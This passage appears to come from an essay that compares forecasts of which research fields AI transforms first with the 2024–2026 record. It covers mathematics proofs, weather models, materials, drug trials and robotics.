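Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) says that which AI-driven changes come first would depend on factors including investment, technical requirements, the time people need to adopt a technology and whether one technology makes another likely. The essay argues that the order "might be pretty malleable", so people could choose to bring useful technologies forward. It suggests starting with tools that help people understand events and coordinate, because these could help with later dangers. This resembles Bostrom's proposal to develop protective technologies first. A malleable order is also harder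 to predict, because a convincing forecast could lead people to change it.

Differences between countries make the order harder to predict. Chinese companies often build a nuclear reactor four to six years faster than Georgia Power did at Vogtle, which is about as much time as AI saves on the hypothetical reactor. A technology arrives once it works in one place, so the country with the quickest process may matter more than the average country. But a country with quick approvals may lack the scientists, machines or patients the work requires.

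### The record from 2024 to 2026

The results so far fit the simple order fairly well:

| Field | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures |
| Software and AI research | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed |
| Chips, data centres and power plants | AI helped with design, but factories and grid connections remained slow |
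| Proteins and weather | AI forecasts entered routine use, and AI-designed proteins bound to their targets |
| New materials | researchers made four of 68,000 predicted superconductors |
| Biology and medicine | some AI-assisted drugs did well in trials, but none gained full approval |
| Robots and factories | humanoids began a narrow range of factory work |
| Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation | chemists placed carbon atoms in pairs, and a simulated fly brain reproduced parts of feeding |

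Mathematics is the clearest case. DeBardeleben tracks a public table of records for the most points a network can have when each point has a limited number of links and any point can be reached from any other within a limited number of steps. The table covers 126 versions of this problem. In 2026, people had reported 192 new records by 7 October, which changed 80 of the 126 entries. Older reporting is incomplete, and the table doesn't show how many records came from AI, but the rise coincided with the arrival of AI systems that could search for such networks.

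In experimental science, by contrast, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) calls the list of discoveries that AI made and experiments confirmed "short". It also describes a weather model that produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Both findings fit the predicted order.

The match is less impressive as a test of forecasting, because DeBardeleben and Tomašev and colleagues wrote after AI had solved famous mathematics problems and were partly describing what had happened. Earlier forecasters had the order roughly right but badly underestimated the speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse deserve more credit for putting mathematics near the front in March 2025. Duraisamy ranked it first that November, but thought a tenfold speed-up was plausible and expected people to stay involved. In September 2025 Epoch AI correctly predicted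 that desk-based research would gain more than experimental work, but named proving a substantial new theorem as a task on which AI had shown little improvement. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result a year later.

Ranking fields by how quickly researchers were adopting AI would have failed to predict the order. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) followed the use of AI in 46 fields from 1985 to 2024 and found recent exponential growth in all of them except mathematics. Mathematics would therefore have ranked last, less than two years before its most dramatic results. Medicine adopted AI rapidly, but its trials still take years.

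The first two places on the list were also reversed for a while. AI made its major advance in protein structure in 2020 and beat conventional weather forecasts in 2023. Patel recalls that language models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Early systems learned patterns from large datasets, so fields with such datasets gained first. Mathematics moved ahead only when general-purpose models learned to reason through long problems. The order could change again if AI gains another ability, such as controlling robots well.

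The record is only a partial test of automated research, because AI has made a great deal of thinking easier but people still do most of the physical work in laboratories, factories and hospitals. The gap between mathematics and chemistry might shrink if robots could do that work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Laboratory chemistry requires much more than folding laundry does, so tests of research with automated physical work may not begin for years.

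Three years is also too short to judge the slowest fields. At the average pace, a drug that entered its first trial at the start of 2024 would now be early in phase 2. Even if AI had chosen a perfect target and designed a perfect molecule, doctors would not yet know that the drug worked.
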